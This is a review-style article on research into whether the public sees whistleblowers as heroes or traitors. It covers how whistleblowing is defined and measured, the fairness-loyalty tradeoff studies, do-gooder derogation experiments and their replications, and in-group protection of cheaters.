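# Public perceptions of whistleblowers as heroes or traitors

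## What counts as whistleblowing and how public judgment is measured

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses its wrongdoing, or a danger it creates, to someone who may be able to act on it. Whistleblowers have exposed accounting fraud, unsafe products, faked research and secret surveillance. People often disagree about whether a whistleblower showed courage and made a sacrifice for the common good or betrayed colleagues, probably for personal gain.

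In 2019 Alexander Vindman, a US Army lieutenant colonel and Ukraine expert on the National Security Council, raised concerns about a phone call in which, he alleged, President Donald Trump pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. He went first to lawyers and superior officers, and later testified in the impeachment inquiry. *Understanding Why Some Whistleblowers are Venerated and Others Vilified* (Atkinson, Wesselmann and Lannin, 2022) recounts that some people viewed him as a hero for the risk he took, while some politicians and right-wing outlets described him as a villain. Within a year of testifying, he had lost his White House post and retired from the military.

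Researchers have tried to find out what leads people to see a whistleblower as a hero or a traitor. Their results are easy to misread because they define whistleblowers differently and ask people different questions about them.

### Defining whistleblowing

Many researchers start from a definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They define whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organization of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to "persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) note in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods, that this excludes investigative journalists, because they are not members of the organization, and complaints to friends and family, because the recipient must be someone who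 may be able to effect action. The whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice herself. She must believe the organization has no right to engage in it, so suggesting improvements to a policy she dislikes is a different form of dissent. She may stay anonymous, and she may hold a job that requires her to report, such as internal auditor.

Near and Miceli count reports that stay inside the organization as whistleblowing. They argue that a complaint that goes around the chain of command challenges the organization's authority structure, whoever receives it. They also had a practical reason, which was that nobody had yet compared people who report internally with people who report externally, and researchers could only discover the differences by studying both.

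Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a much narrower definition, in which whistleblowing is a dissenting act of public accusation that necessarily involves disloyalty to the organization. The person must freely choose to make the disclosure, and it must go to an outside party. An employee who reports evidence of fraud only to the compliance department is a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition but not under Jubb's, which probably also excludes an auditor with a duty to report. Jubb's definition is wider in one respect, since it includes consultants and contractors who have privileged access to an organization's information.

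A definition that requires disloyalty and disclosure outside the organization limits a study of public opinion to the cases most likely to divide people. By Near and Miceli's definition, Vindman was a whistleblower from his first conversation with the lawyers, whereas by Jubb's he became one no earlier than his testimony.

Neither definition requires a good motive. An accountant who exposes her firm's fraud out of spite is still a whistleblower. Other definitions do include motive. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes one that describes the voluntary release of non-public information "as a moral protest". That wording would be awkward here because a large part of what the studies set out to measure is whether observers credit a whistleblower with a good motive. British government guidance, in *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, instead requires the worker to reasonably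 believe that the report is in the public interest.

### Routes of disclosure

An internal report goes to someone inside the organization, such as a manager or the compliance department. A report to authorities goes to a regulator, the police or another official body. A disclosure to the press goes to journalists or directly to the public. Many whistleblowers use more than one route, reporting internally first and going public when nothing happens.

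Brotzeller and colleagues (2025) used a short story in which several employees of an insurance company misadvise potential customers about the risks and benefits of its products, and a colleague named Stephan finds out. In one version he keeps the information to himself. In the others he passes it to the company's compliance department, to the German financial regulator BaFin, or to a national daily newspaper.

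Studies label types of whistleblowing differently. Brotzeller and colleagues call a report to authorities "external whistleblowing" and a disclosure to the press "public whistleblowing". Fischer and Gollwitzer use "external" for any disclosure outside the organization, including to the press. A finding about "external" whistleblowers may therefore concern reports to authorities, the press or both. Lawyers distinguish more sharply between these routes. The law firm Linklaters writes in *Blowing the whistle to the media* that a British tribunal will almost always rank the media last among appropriate recipients.

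### Reporting, approving and protecting

"Would I report this?" is a question about one's own conduct. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe a study of this kind, in which people said how likely they would be to blow the whistle on a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. "Do I think well of someone who did?" is a question about another person. Brotzeller and colleagues frame this as a moral character judgment, an observer's rating of the whistleblower's moral traits, such as honesty and fairness. "Should the law protect or punish this person?" is a question about policy.

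People can admire a whistleblower, support legal protection for whistleblowers, and be willing to report wrongdoing themselves, but one of these views does not imply the others. A respondent may doubt that she would have the nerve to report, and admire whistleblowers for that reason. Another may believe that a leaker followed his conscience and still want him tried for breaking secrecy laws. A third may dislike an employee who reported for the reward money, yet favor a law that protects her because everyone gains from what she disclosed. So neither a poll in which most people oppose prosecution nor a study of who would report can establish that most people see whistleblowers as heroes.

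People who approve of whistleblowers do not always help them. *Constructing the Heroic Whistleblower* (Richardson and McGlynn, 2021) cites research in which whistleblowers received little public support from friends and colleagues, some of whom backed them in private.

### Kinds of evidence

Polls about named people, such as Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by US intelligence agencies, measure judgment as the public forms it, under the influence of news coverage, party loyalty and the whistleblower's personality. But the cases differ in many ways at once, so these polls cannot show which difference made the public like one whistleblower more than another.

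Surveys of general attitudes measure opinions of whistleblowers as a class. In a survey by Franco and colleagues (2011), cited by Richardson and McGlynn, the public generally considered whistleblowers heroic, but over a quarter of the sample found whistleblowing neither heroic nor altruistic. Such surveys are useful for comparing groups or countries, but each respondent supplies their own example. One may picture a nurse who reports an unsafe ward and another a soldier who leaks classified files, and both answers count toward the same percentage.

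A vignette experiment removes that ambiguity. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a short story, such as the one about Stephan, that differ in one or more details, then ask them to rate the person in it. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a reliable difference in average ratings to the details they changed. The method is also cheap and works online, so samples can be large.

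The main thing missing from a vignette is conflict. The narrator presents the wrongdoing as fact, whereas the public in a real case hears an accusation and a denial and has to decide whom to believe. Few participants have any tie to the fictional company. They may also guess which answer looks good, and giving it has no consequences for them, a weakness that Fischer and Gollwitzer stress in scenario studies of reporting.

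In laboratory games, the decision to blow the whistle affects how much real money people receive. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in which each firm had a manager and two employees who earned money by doing sums. The manager could "break the law", which took money from participants playing members of the public and gave it to the firm. The employees stated in advance whether they would blow the whistle if this happened. Whistleblowing cost both the whistleblower and the manager money and brought the public no financial benefit. Across all versions of the game, 33% chose to blow the whistle.

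Participants have money at stake, so posturing costs them some of it. But the "firm" lasts only as long as the experiment, and nobody in it can lose a career or the company of colleagues. The 33% figure also measures reporting rather than judgment of whistleblowers. To measure judgment, a game has to let other players reward or punish the whistleblower.

### Predicted and actual whistleblowing

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) gives the best reason to distrust what people say they would do. In this experiment at VU University Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then explained that he was studying sensory deprivation. He said that six people in an earlier study in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had begged to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would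 have spoiled the data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive.

In the staged scenario, the participant's task was to write a message persuading the named students to take part. The message had to use at least two of four words ("exciting", "incredible", "great", "superb") and could not mention the negative effects. The experimenter left the participant alone for three minutes to think and then for seven minutes in a second room to write. The second room also had a mailbox and forms from the university's research committee, which the participant could use to report the study anonymously as unethical.

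A separate group of students read a detailed description of the setting and predicted what they and the average student at their university would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Blew the whistle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself (138 students) | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Prediction for the average student (same 138) | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Actual behavior (149 students) | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

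Almost two in three expected to blow the whistle, but fewer than one in ten did. Even the whistleblowers were not especially defiant, since nine of the 14 wrote the message before reporting the study anonymously. Personality tests did not distinguish the whistleblowers from the others, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison was weak because there were so few whistleblowers.

Part of the gap may come from the method. A written description can mention the option of reporting, while the students in the laboratory had to notice it and see its point themselves. The researchers suspect that some of the 21 students who refused never realized they could do more, but that cannot explain why 114 others wrote the message.

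The 9.4% figure comes from one staged experiment in Amsterdam and is not a general rate of whistleblowing. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024) cites two surveys of employees who had witnessed wrongdoing at work. Among those on a military base, 26% reported it, as did 39% of those in the Australian public sector. Both rates are well below what people predict in scenario studies. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared a few studies of each type and found rates of 64.5% and 88% in scenarios, against 9.4% and 31.5% in staged situations. The comparison is rough because they chose the studies partly for convenience, and the 64.5% and 9.4% both come from the Amsterdam experiment.

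Bocchiaro and colleagues conclude that scenario research yields "spurious conclusions of limited generalizability". The warning is fair for studies that ask people to predict their own conduct, since a student making that prediction is guessing about pressure she has never felt. It applies much less to research on public perceptions, because a participant who rates Stephan is judging a stranger from a short account, roughly as a newspaper reader does.

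Fischer and Gollwitzer are less critical of scenarios about reporting. They would not use them to estimate how common whistleblowing is, but accept them as a first step in finding out what is associated with it. Even this use needs care, because in a meta-analysis they cite, the factors that predicted intentions did not always predict behavior. People are also poor at identifying what drives whistleblowing. In a study described in Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, participants misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others, and expected organizational factors to matter far more than they appear to.

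### How observers weigh a disclosure

Atkinson and colleagues propose that observers disagree because each weighs the whistleblower's apparent intentions and the likely consequences of the disclosure. Circumstances matter because they change one or both of these impressions. An engineer who loses her job for revealing a dangerous defect looks sincere, and her disclosure may prevent injuries. If she stood to collect a large reward, her intentions would look more doubtful, even though the disclosure would prevent the same injuries. An observer can also accept that a leaker meant well but condemn him because she expects the leak to get people killed.

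Observers cannot see a whistleblower's intentions, so they have to infer them and may be wrong. A central point in Brotzeller and colleagues' work is that people respond to the motive they attribute to a whistleblower, whatever the actual motive was.

The consequences people expect from a disclosure depend in turn on what they already think of the organization. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that people who see a gap between an organization's professed values and its conduct view a whistleblower as a reformer, while those who see no gap believe there is nothing to reform and the disclosure only does damage.

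Atkinson and colleagues expect many people to resist the evidence that should settle whether the gap exists. They attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. An employee who thinks of herself as a decent person, and whose job is part of who she is, does not want to learn that her employer is corrupt. She could leave or demand change, but it is easier to decide that the whistleblower is a liar or a crank. The same can happen to people who had no part in the wrongdoing. A practicing Catholic who learns that a bishop covered up sexual abuse will probably feel more of this discomfort than someone who has left the church.

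Atkinson and colleagues borrow five conditions for hero status from Richardson and McGlynn. The heroic whistleblower acts from altruism, took no part in the wrongdoing, runs a high risk, brings about constructive change, and would do it again. The list is weak evidence of public opinion, because Richardson and McGlynn derived it from earlier research and from interviews with 32 whistleblowers, mostly conducted for other projects, and did not ask observers to rate anyone against it. Bringing about change is also an odd test of character, since it depends heavily on what other people do with the disclosure.

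The framework comes from a theoretical review with no new data, so its claims are hypotheses. Researchers could test the dissonance account's implication that stronger proof of wrongdoing should improve a whistleblower's standing with outsiders but could worsen it among people who identify with the organization.

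## Fairness against loyalty

Psychologists who study whistleblowing often explain the disagreement over it as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. Fairness requires treating everyone by the same rules, while loyalty requires favoring one's own group. An employee who reports a colleague for fraud treats him as she would treat any other fraudster, but she denies him the protection he might expect from a friend. *The psychology of whistleblowing* (Dungan, Waytz and Young, 2015) compares whistleblowing to an optical illusion, because the same act can look like justice to one person and betrayal to another.

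Moral foundations theory proposes that people judge right and wrong by five separate standards: fairness, loyalty, harm, authority and purity. Researchers measure these with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgments. One fairness item is "whether or not someone was denied his or her rights", and one loyalty item is "whether or not someone did something to betray his or her group".

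Suppose a nurse reveals that colleagues on her ward sedate patients without their consent. The patients were denied their rights, but the nurse has, in a sense, betrayed her group. This conflict is the fairness-loyalty tradeoff, and for someone who cares about both values, their opinion of the nurse will depend on which one they think matters more.

### The five studies of 2013

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether the way people resolve the conflict between fairness and loyalty predicts their willingness to report wrongdoing. They recruited all their participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

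In Study 1, 83 people answered three fairness items and three loyalty items from the questionnaire. They also chose whether a fair or a loyal person was morally better, and which they would rather have as a friend. The researchers combined the answers into a single score that was higher for people who favored fairness over loyalty. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a family member for each of seven offenses. The offenses ranged from taking $1 from a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a store owner.

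The fairness-over-loyalty score correlated with willingness to report at .28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. Neither the fairness items nor the loyalty items predicted reporting on their own. Part of the correlation may come from how the questions are worded. One loyalty item asks whether people should be loyal to family members "even when they have done something wrong", and agreeing with that is close to saying that one would not report a brother.

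Study 2a tested whether values cause reporting, which a correlation cannot show. The researchers tried to change which value people had in mind by randomly assigning 142 people to write short essays on the importance of either fairness or loyalty. One prompt was to explain why it is more important to be just than to be loyal. Everyone then answered the same questions about the seven offenses. Average willingness to report was 4.98 among those who had written about fairness and 4.47 among those who had written about loyalty.

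Participants might have guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers. Study 2b therefore presented the essays and the reporting questions to 151 new people as two unrelated studies. The difference was smaller, at 4.67 against 4.30, but still statistically significant. Nobody in either experiment wrote a neutral essay, so it is unclear whether writing about fairness made people more willing to report, writing about loyalty made them less willing, or both.

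The essays mattered most when the offender was close to the participant:

| Offender | Study 2a: fairness essay | Study 2a: loyalty essay | Study 2b: fairness essay | Study 2b: loyalty essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 3.45 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.17 |

The difference was significant for family and friends in both experiments. It was borderline for acquaintances and too small to distinguish from chance for strangers. This pattern makes sense if people feel they owe strangers no loyalty that would compete with fairness. But the researchers had not predicted it, and only Study 2a gave clear evidence that closeness changed the effect. In Study 1, the correlation was almost as high for strangers (.22) as for family members (.25).

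In Study 3, the researchers asked 61 people to recall a time when they had reported someone they knew for doing wrong, and 74 to recall a time when they had chosen not to. Both groups rated, from 1 to 10, how much fairness and loyalty had driven their decision. Among those who had reported, fairness averaged 7.98 and loyalty 4.72. Among those who had kept quiet, fairness averaged 4.51 and loyalty 7.55. This is weak evidence about what caused the decisions, because people may remember their reasons in a flattering way. For example, someone who kept quiet out of fear may remember doing so out of loyalty to a friend.

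In Study 4, 157 people wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers. They then did a typing task and saw obviously substandard work that they were led to believe came from the previous participant. The researchers asked whether this person had broken the site's rules and whether to block him from future studies. The combined score for the two questions was 4.36 among people who had written about fairness and 3.72 among those who had written about loyalty.

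The worker in Study 4 was a stranger, yet the essays still had an effect. Perhaps writing about loyalty to fellow workers led people to see him as a colleague. Participants also had reason to think he could lose work because of their answers, which makes this study more realistic than a hypothetical one. But they risked nothing themselves, and they did not have to come forward, since the researchers asked them directly.

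Much of this research concerns cases very different from an employee exposing her employer. Waytz and colleagues define whistleblowing broadly, as reporting someone's unethical behavior to a third party, which includes telling the police about a cousin who sprays graffiti. Of the seven offenses in the first three experiments, only embezzlement was set in a workplace.

### Federal employees and five-year-olds

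Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, looked for the same tradeoff among people who had witnessed wrongdoing at work. They used a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, but only 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, so the evidence is weaker than a reader might assume from the full sample size. They mainly compared the 1,764 who reported the activity to someone able to act with the 1,312 who did not report it.

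The researchers grouped the survey questions into 14 factors. The loyalty factor covered worries such as harming the agency's reputation, getting someone in trouble or seeming disloyal. The survey had no close equivalent of the fairness items, so the researchers used a factor called concern for others, which included statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me".

Concern for others was the strongest of the 14 predictors. Each additional point on its five-point scale was associated with 32% higher odds of having reported, while each point on the four-point loyalty scale was associated with 12% lower odds. Doubts about whether the wrongdoing was serious or provable mattered somewhat more than loyalty, with 17% lower odds per point. The loyalty result became marginal once the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it cost.

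Loyalty looked much more important when employees who had seen wrongdoing said what they would do in hypothetical cases, where it was the strongest of 14 predictors. The 2013 studies also relied mostly on hypothetical questions, so they may exaggerate how much loyalty affects what people actually do.

Employees answered the survey after making their decisions, and those who had kept quiet may have stressed loyalty to justify their silence. Dungan and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 150 employed people recruited online. These participants answered questions about all 14 factors before learning that the survey was about whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether they said they would report wrongdoing.

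As mentioned earlier, these participants misjudged what drives whistleblowing. When they rated 14 factors that might decide whether someone at their organization spoke up, they rated protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and how fairly the organization treated people highest. Concern for others came ninth and loyalty eleventh. Someone who thinks that fear and legal protection decide who speaks up may give whistleblowers too little credit for acting on conscience, but the researchers did not ask what participants thought of anyone who had reported.

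The federal survey also found that neither loyalty nor concern for others predicted whether employees reported wrongdoing internally or outside the organization. This casts doubt on the idea that those who go outside care less about loyalty. Employees who considered their organization fair, or who had learned from it how to report wrongdoing, were more likely to report internally.

Young children also show a version of the tradeoff. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, Misch, Over and Carpenter (2018) tested 96 five-year-olds in German daycare centers. An experimenter put each child and four puppets into a green or a yellow group by drawing scarves from a box. The child then saw two puppets, from either the child's own group or the other one, steal one or nine of the ten gemstones in a purse. When the experimenter returned, she prompted the child, more and more directly, to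 say what had happened.

Most children (82%) told her. After the small theft, they reported both groups about equally often. After the large theft, they were significantly less likely to report their own group than the other group. Loyalty seemed to count more after the more serious theft, when the group had more to lose. With only 24 children in each condition, the result needs repeating, and some children may have feared sharing the punishment. Still, a scarf drawn from a box a few minutes earlier was enough to affect what children reported.

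### Loyalty to a wider group

Thinking about loyalty can make people more willing to report unethical behavior. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) in which reminding people of loyalty to their group had this effect. The result is easier to explain if people thought the wrongdoer was harming the group than if loyalty simply means protecting the wrongdoer.

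van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, argue that many whistleblowers face a conflict between two loyalties. They give the example of Sophie Zhang, who in 2020 alleged that Facebook had allowed politicians to misuse its platform. She described herself as caught between her loyalties to the company and to "the world as a whole". On this view, loyalty can push the same person toward silence or toward disclosure, depending on which group she has in mind.

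The researchers propose that a loyal person's willingness to report misconduct depends partly on how abstractly they think. Construal level theory holds that people think about nearby events in concrete detail and distant events in broad categories. Someone thinking concretely about a colleague's misconduct pictures the colleague, his family and the awkward meeting that would follow, while someone thinking abstractly is more likely to picture the profession or the public. Because disclosure usually benefits the wider group at the expense of the narrower one, abstract thinking should make loyal people more willing to report. It should have less effect on people focused on fairness, who apply the same rules to every group.

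In the first experiment, 393 people completed a test of how abstractly they tend to think. For example, they chose whether "analyzing a dataset" is better described as "identifying trends" or as "comparing numbers". They then wrote essays on fairness or loyalty, modeled on those from 2013, and evaluated survey answers in which a fellow worker had plainly lied. Among those who wrote about loyalty, more abstract thinkers were more willing to mark the answers as untrustworthy, but abstract thinking made no significant difference among those who wrote about fairness.

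The second experiment, with 192 people, tried to make participants think more or less abstractly by changing when the offense took place. They saw the work of someone who had been asked to write the numbers from 1 to 30 in words but had entered only 1, 2 and 30, in digits. The researchers said he had done this either 24 hours or 12 months earlier, then asked participants whether he had broken the site's rules. After the loyalty essay, the average rating rose from 4.44 for the recent offense to 5.09 for the old one, as predicted. After the fairness essay, it fell from 5.41 to 4.76, which the researchers had not predicted. One explanation they consider is that recent misconduct provokes stronger emotion, which may spur people who care about fairness.

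The abstraction account is promising but far from established. The combined effect of essay and abstraction was significant in both experiments, but it was small. The researchers tested the separate changes in the second experiment with one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to reach significance. Neither change would have been significant in the usual two-sided tests. A 12-month gap may also affect people in ways unrelated to abstraction.

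The experiments also raise doubts about the size of the original effect. No other team appears to have published an exact repeat of the 2013 studies, and these two experiments come closest. In both, people who wrote about fairness were slightly more willing to report on average than those who wrote about loyalty, but neither difference was statistically significant. The first experiment had more than twice as many participants as any of the 2013 studies, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they found. However, it used a different offense and different questions. The essays probably do affect reporting in some circumstances, but by less than in the 2013 studies.

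The idea of loyalty to a wider group can also be used to defend whistleblowers against the charge of betrayal. In their 2013 paper, Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting disclosure as a "larger loyalty", a phrase they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. In this defense, loyalty matters, but society has a stronger claim to it than the employer does. *The Whistle-Blower's Quandary*, a 2013 *New York Times* article by Waytz, Dungan and Young, notes that many people were already defending Edward Snowden in this way.

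The defense that Snowden was loyal to a wider group answers one criticism of him well. The columnist David Brooks wrote that Snowden "betrayed his employers", and a defender can reply that he owed more to the public than to an intelligence contractor. The defense is weaker against people who call him a traitor to his country, since they are already appealing to the same large group his defenders have in mind when they say he protected the rights of all Americans. Appealing to a wider group will not settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the disclosures helped or harmed the country. The defense works better for an accountant who exposes her firm's fraud, since few people would put the firm's interests above the public's.

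### Judging other people who report

Almost all of these studies measure people's own willingness to report, not their opinion of others who do. One exception is the third study by van Houwelingen and colleagues, who gave 355 people two dilemmas, one about a political aide with damaging information about a politician and one about a researcher whose lab colleagues used questionable methods. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to blow the whistle and how acceptable it would be not to. They also said how important being loyal was to them.

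People who valued loyalty more did not approve of whistleblowing less, as they would if valuing loyalty made people condemn whistleblowers. The correlation was .09, slightly positive but not statistically significant. Valuing loyalty was associated with greater approval mainly among people who also identified strongly with all humanity, which fits the idea of a larger loyalty. Because the researchers measured these attitudes without changing them, the result cannot show that a wider sense of identity causes approval.

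The result counts against the simple claim that people who care about loyalty see whistleblowers as traitors, but it does not refute the fairness-loyalty tradeoff. Participants rated how much they valued loyalty but did not rank it against fairness, and in the 2013 research only the ranking predicted willingness to report. The aide's dilemma was also fairly mild, since he would be telling the rest of his own party.

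*Judgments toward displays of national (dis)loyalty* (2024) reports that people judged loyalty and disloyalty differently in members of their own nation than in members of other nations, especially if they held conservation values, which favor tradition, conformity and security. People also valued loyalty in citizens of adversary nations, particularly when their own nation's interests were not at stake. This suggests that people may judge leakers from their own country differently from leakers from a rival one, although the study did not examine judgments of whistleblowers specifically.

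Differences in values might also explain political disagreement about whistleblowers. In their newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues point out that American liberals tend to focus more on fairness and conservatives more on loyalty, and suggest that this may help explain the split over Snowden. They did not test the idea, and Snowden had admirers on both sides. Dungan and colleagues note in their 2015 review that the liberal filmmaker Michael Moore and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck both called him a hero. Some surveys find less favorable views of whistleblowing in more collectivist countries, which is also consistent with a role for loyalty, but such countries differ in many other ways.

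Most members of the public know neither the whistleblower nor the people she accuses. If loyalty matters only when the observer has a tie to the accused, it should have little effect on general public opinion and a large effect among colleagues, party supporters or fellow citizens. But people may also object to disloyalty between strangers, as when a man turns in his own brother. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking outsiders to judge a whistleblower and varying how close she was to the wrongdoer. None of the experiments on the fairness-loyalty tradeoff described here did that.

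## How colleagues and the wider public judge the same act

Suppose a worker at a food factory tells inspectors that her managers have been relabeling spoiled meat. For shoppers who hear about it on the news, the main result is safer food. Her colleagues may lose shifts while the plant is closed, face questions about what they knew, and find that the factory's name looks bad on a job application. A colleague and a shopper with the same values could therefore reach opposite verdicts on her.

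Colleagues also know things that the public does not. They may know that a whistleblower had a grudge against the manager she accused, or that she had raised the problem for years while nobody listened. If colleagues judge her more harshly than outsiders do, self-interest is one explanation, but they may also have good reasons. Experiments can help separate these explanations by giving everyone the same facts and changing only the observer's relationship to the group.

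### When the group matters to the observer

Pacilli, Giovannelli and colleagues (2023), in *Heroes or traitors?*, measured people's overall impressions of whistleblowers, their emotions and how they intended to behave. Participants reacted negatively to whistleblowers in the first study and positively in the second. Because the two studies could have differed in many ways, the researchers ran a third that varied how relevant the setting was to participants. When it was highly relevant, participants thought poorly of whistleblowers, and when it was not, they thought well of them.

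Self-relevance overlaps with membership but differs from it. A temp who spends a month at a bank may not care what anyone says about it, while a woman who graduated 20 years ago may take an accusation against her old university personally. The result fits Atkinson and colleagues' suggestion that people resist learning that an organization they identify with is corrupt. How much participants valued loyalty and fairness also influenced their evaluations, so the fairness-loyalty tradeoff seems to affect how people judge whistleblowers as well as whether they would report wrongdoing themselves.

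A setting can be relevant to someone because she is proud of the group, stands to lose money, or took part in the wrongdoing. These reasons predict hostility from different people, and researchers have studied some of them separately.

### The black sheep effect

People sometimes judge a member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Magnus-Sharpe (2023), in a news release about research at Cornell University, explains that morality helps hold a group together, so a member who breaks the group's moral rules threatens it more than an outsider who breaks the same rules elsewhere. Rullo, Presaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Omertà in intragroup cheating*, add that members distance themselves from the offender to restore the group's good image.

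Whether colleagues support a whistleblower depends on which act they regard as the offense. If a surgeon's colleagues are ashamed of him for falsifying records, they should be grateful to the person who exposed him. But in a police department with a strong code of silence, officers may see taking bribes as normal and talking to investigators as unforgivable, and so treat the whistleblower as the black sheep.

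Rullo and colleagues cite other research in which people were more forgiving of their own group's wrongs than of another group's, especially when the wrongs benefited the group. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing from the company can probably expect more sympathy at work than one who reports a colleague for overcharging customers on the company's behalf. This is an inference, because the research concerns judgments of wrongdoers, not of the people who report them.

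### Why doing the right thing can cause resentment

If a manager tells two accountants to backdate invoices, and one does it while the other refuses and reports the manager, the one who complied may resent her. She has not criticized him, but he can now see that refusing was possible, and he imagines that she looks down on him. This threatens his view of himself as honest, which he can protect by deciding that she is self-righteous or a troublemaker. An accountant at another firm never faced the choice, so he can admire her without thinking less of himself.

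Psychologists call this reaction do-gooder derogation, which means thinking less of people because they behaved morally. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez tested it in four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008). In Study 1, participants who had made a speech that contradicted their own views disliked a person who had refused on principle to do the same. Uninvolved observers preferred that person to someone who had complied.

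*Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the best-known experiment, which used a detective task. Participants read about a burglary and chose the most likely culprit from three suspects. Two were white, and the third, Steven Jones, was a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi. The researchers wrote the descriptions to make Jones look guilty, and most participants chose him.

Participants then saw a form supposedly from someone else in the study. In one version, he had accused Jones. In the other, he had refused to choose because it was "offensive to make a black man the obvious suspect". Some participants rated him after accusing Jones themselves, and others rated him without having made a choice.

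In Study 2, people who had accused Jones rated the obedient participant 0.50 on average and the rebel −0.67. Observers who had not yet done the task rated them 0.12 and 0.98. The difference between the two groups' preferences was statistically significant, but neither group's preference was significant by itself, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) summarizes the experiment as showing that observers preferred the rebel, which is too strong, since only Study 1 found a significant preference for the rebel. The four studies are better evidence that participants resent rebels than that observers admire them.

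Study 3 repeated the task with 117 men and examined why participants disliked the rebel. Those who had accused Jones expected the rebel to think badly of them, which statistically accounted for their dislike. Study 4 tried to remove the threat to participants' self-image. After accusing Jones, some wrote about a recent time they had lived up to a value that was important to them, while others listed what they had eaten in the past two days. Those who listed food liked the rebel much less than the obedient participant, but those who wrote about a value did not reject him.

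FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, records two attempts to repeat these results and classes both as failures. One was a 2015 repeat of Study 4 with 75 people on Mechanical Turk, part of a large project to check published psychology findings. It found no significant overall difference between its three groups.

That failure is less damning than it sounds. The table shows how people who had accused Jones rated the other participant. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

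| | People in the study | Obedient participant | Rebel | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 49 | 0.50 | −0.67 | .10 |
| Study 3 | 117 | 1.63 | 0.53 | .02 |
| 2015 repeat of Study 4 | 75 | 0.98 | 0.27 | .10 |

Participants judged the rebel less favorably each time. Replication Index points out that the 2015 team based its sample size on Study 4, which had found an unusually large effect, and so recruited too few people to detect a smaller one. Monin also objected that the team had replaced an eight-minute essay written in the laboratory with a short online question. But Replication Index also criticizes the original paper, because the p-values in its first three studies cluster suspiciously close to the significance threshold, which can happen when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result.

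People who went along with something dubious are probably somewhat less fond of the person who refused, but Study 4 likely overstated the difference. The 2015 replication cannot show whether outsiders see that person differently, because all its participants had done the task.

### From rebels to whistleblowers

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish whistleblowing from what they call moral objection. A whistleblower typically reports something clearly unethical to people who are unaware of it, while a moral objector complains about something less blatant to people who are often involved in it. Monin's rebel, the man who refused to accuse Jones, did not report anyone and is much closer to the objector.

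A whistleblower can get her colleagues investigated or fired, which could make them more hostile than an implied reproach alone would. But if the managers kept the wrongdoing secret, most of her colleagues never had the chance to object, so they have no guilt to be defensive about and could be less hostile. Do-gooder derogation should therefore be strongest where many people knew and said nothing. Reinhart gives the example of Frank Serpico, a New York police officer who knew that many of his fellow officers were corrupt and took evidence to the *New York Times*. He later survived a shooting that other officers may have set up.

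*The lost good self* (2019) offers a related explanation for hostility in workplaces where people are morally committed to their jobs. It draws on psychoanalysis and the crisis at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where patients suffered serious neglect. A nurse who joined the profession to help people, but has slowly got used to bad care, may unconsciously see in the whistleblower the good nurse she used to be and hate the whistleblower for reminding her of that loss. This could explain why hostility arises even in caring professions, but it would be hard to test because it relies on feelings people do not know they have.

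### Observers who broke the rules themselves

Rullo and colleagues examined belonging to a group separately from having something to hide. They recruited 108 people in the UK for an online investment game and analysed data from 103. They told participants that their two partners, both actually played by a computer, were either British or from another country (Spain or France). After the first round, participants saw a fake error message saying that the data had been lost. They then had to type in their own winnings and could overstate them to receive more money.

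One of the partners boasted in a chat window that he had cheated. Participants could tell the researcher in the chat or in a comments box at the end. Participants with British partners cheated more themselves and were less likely to report him.

A second experiment gave only some participants the chance to cheat. Those who never had the chance denounced cheats of their own nationality as readily as foreign ones. The researchers conclude that people protected their own group because they had cheated too, and compare this to *omertà*, the code of silence among criminals.

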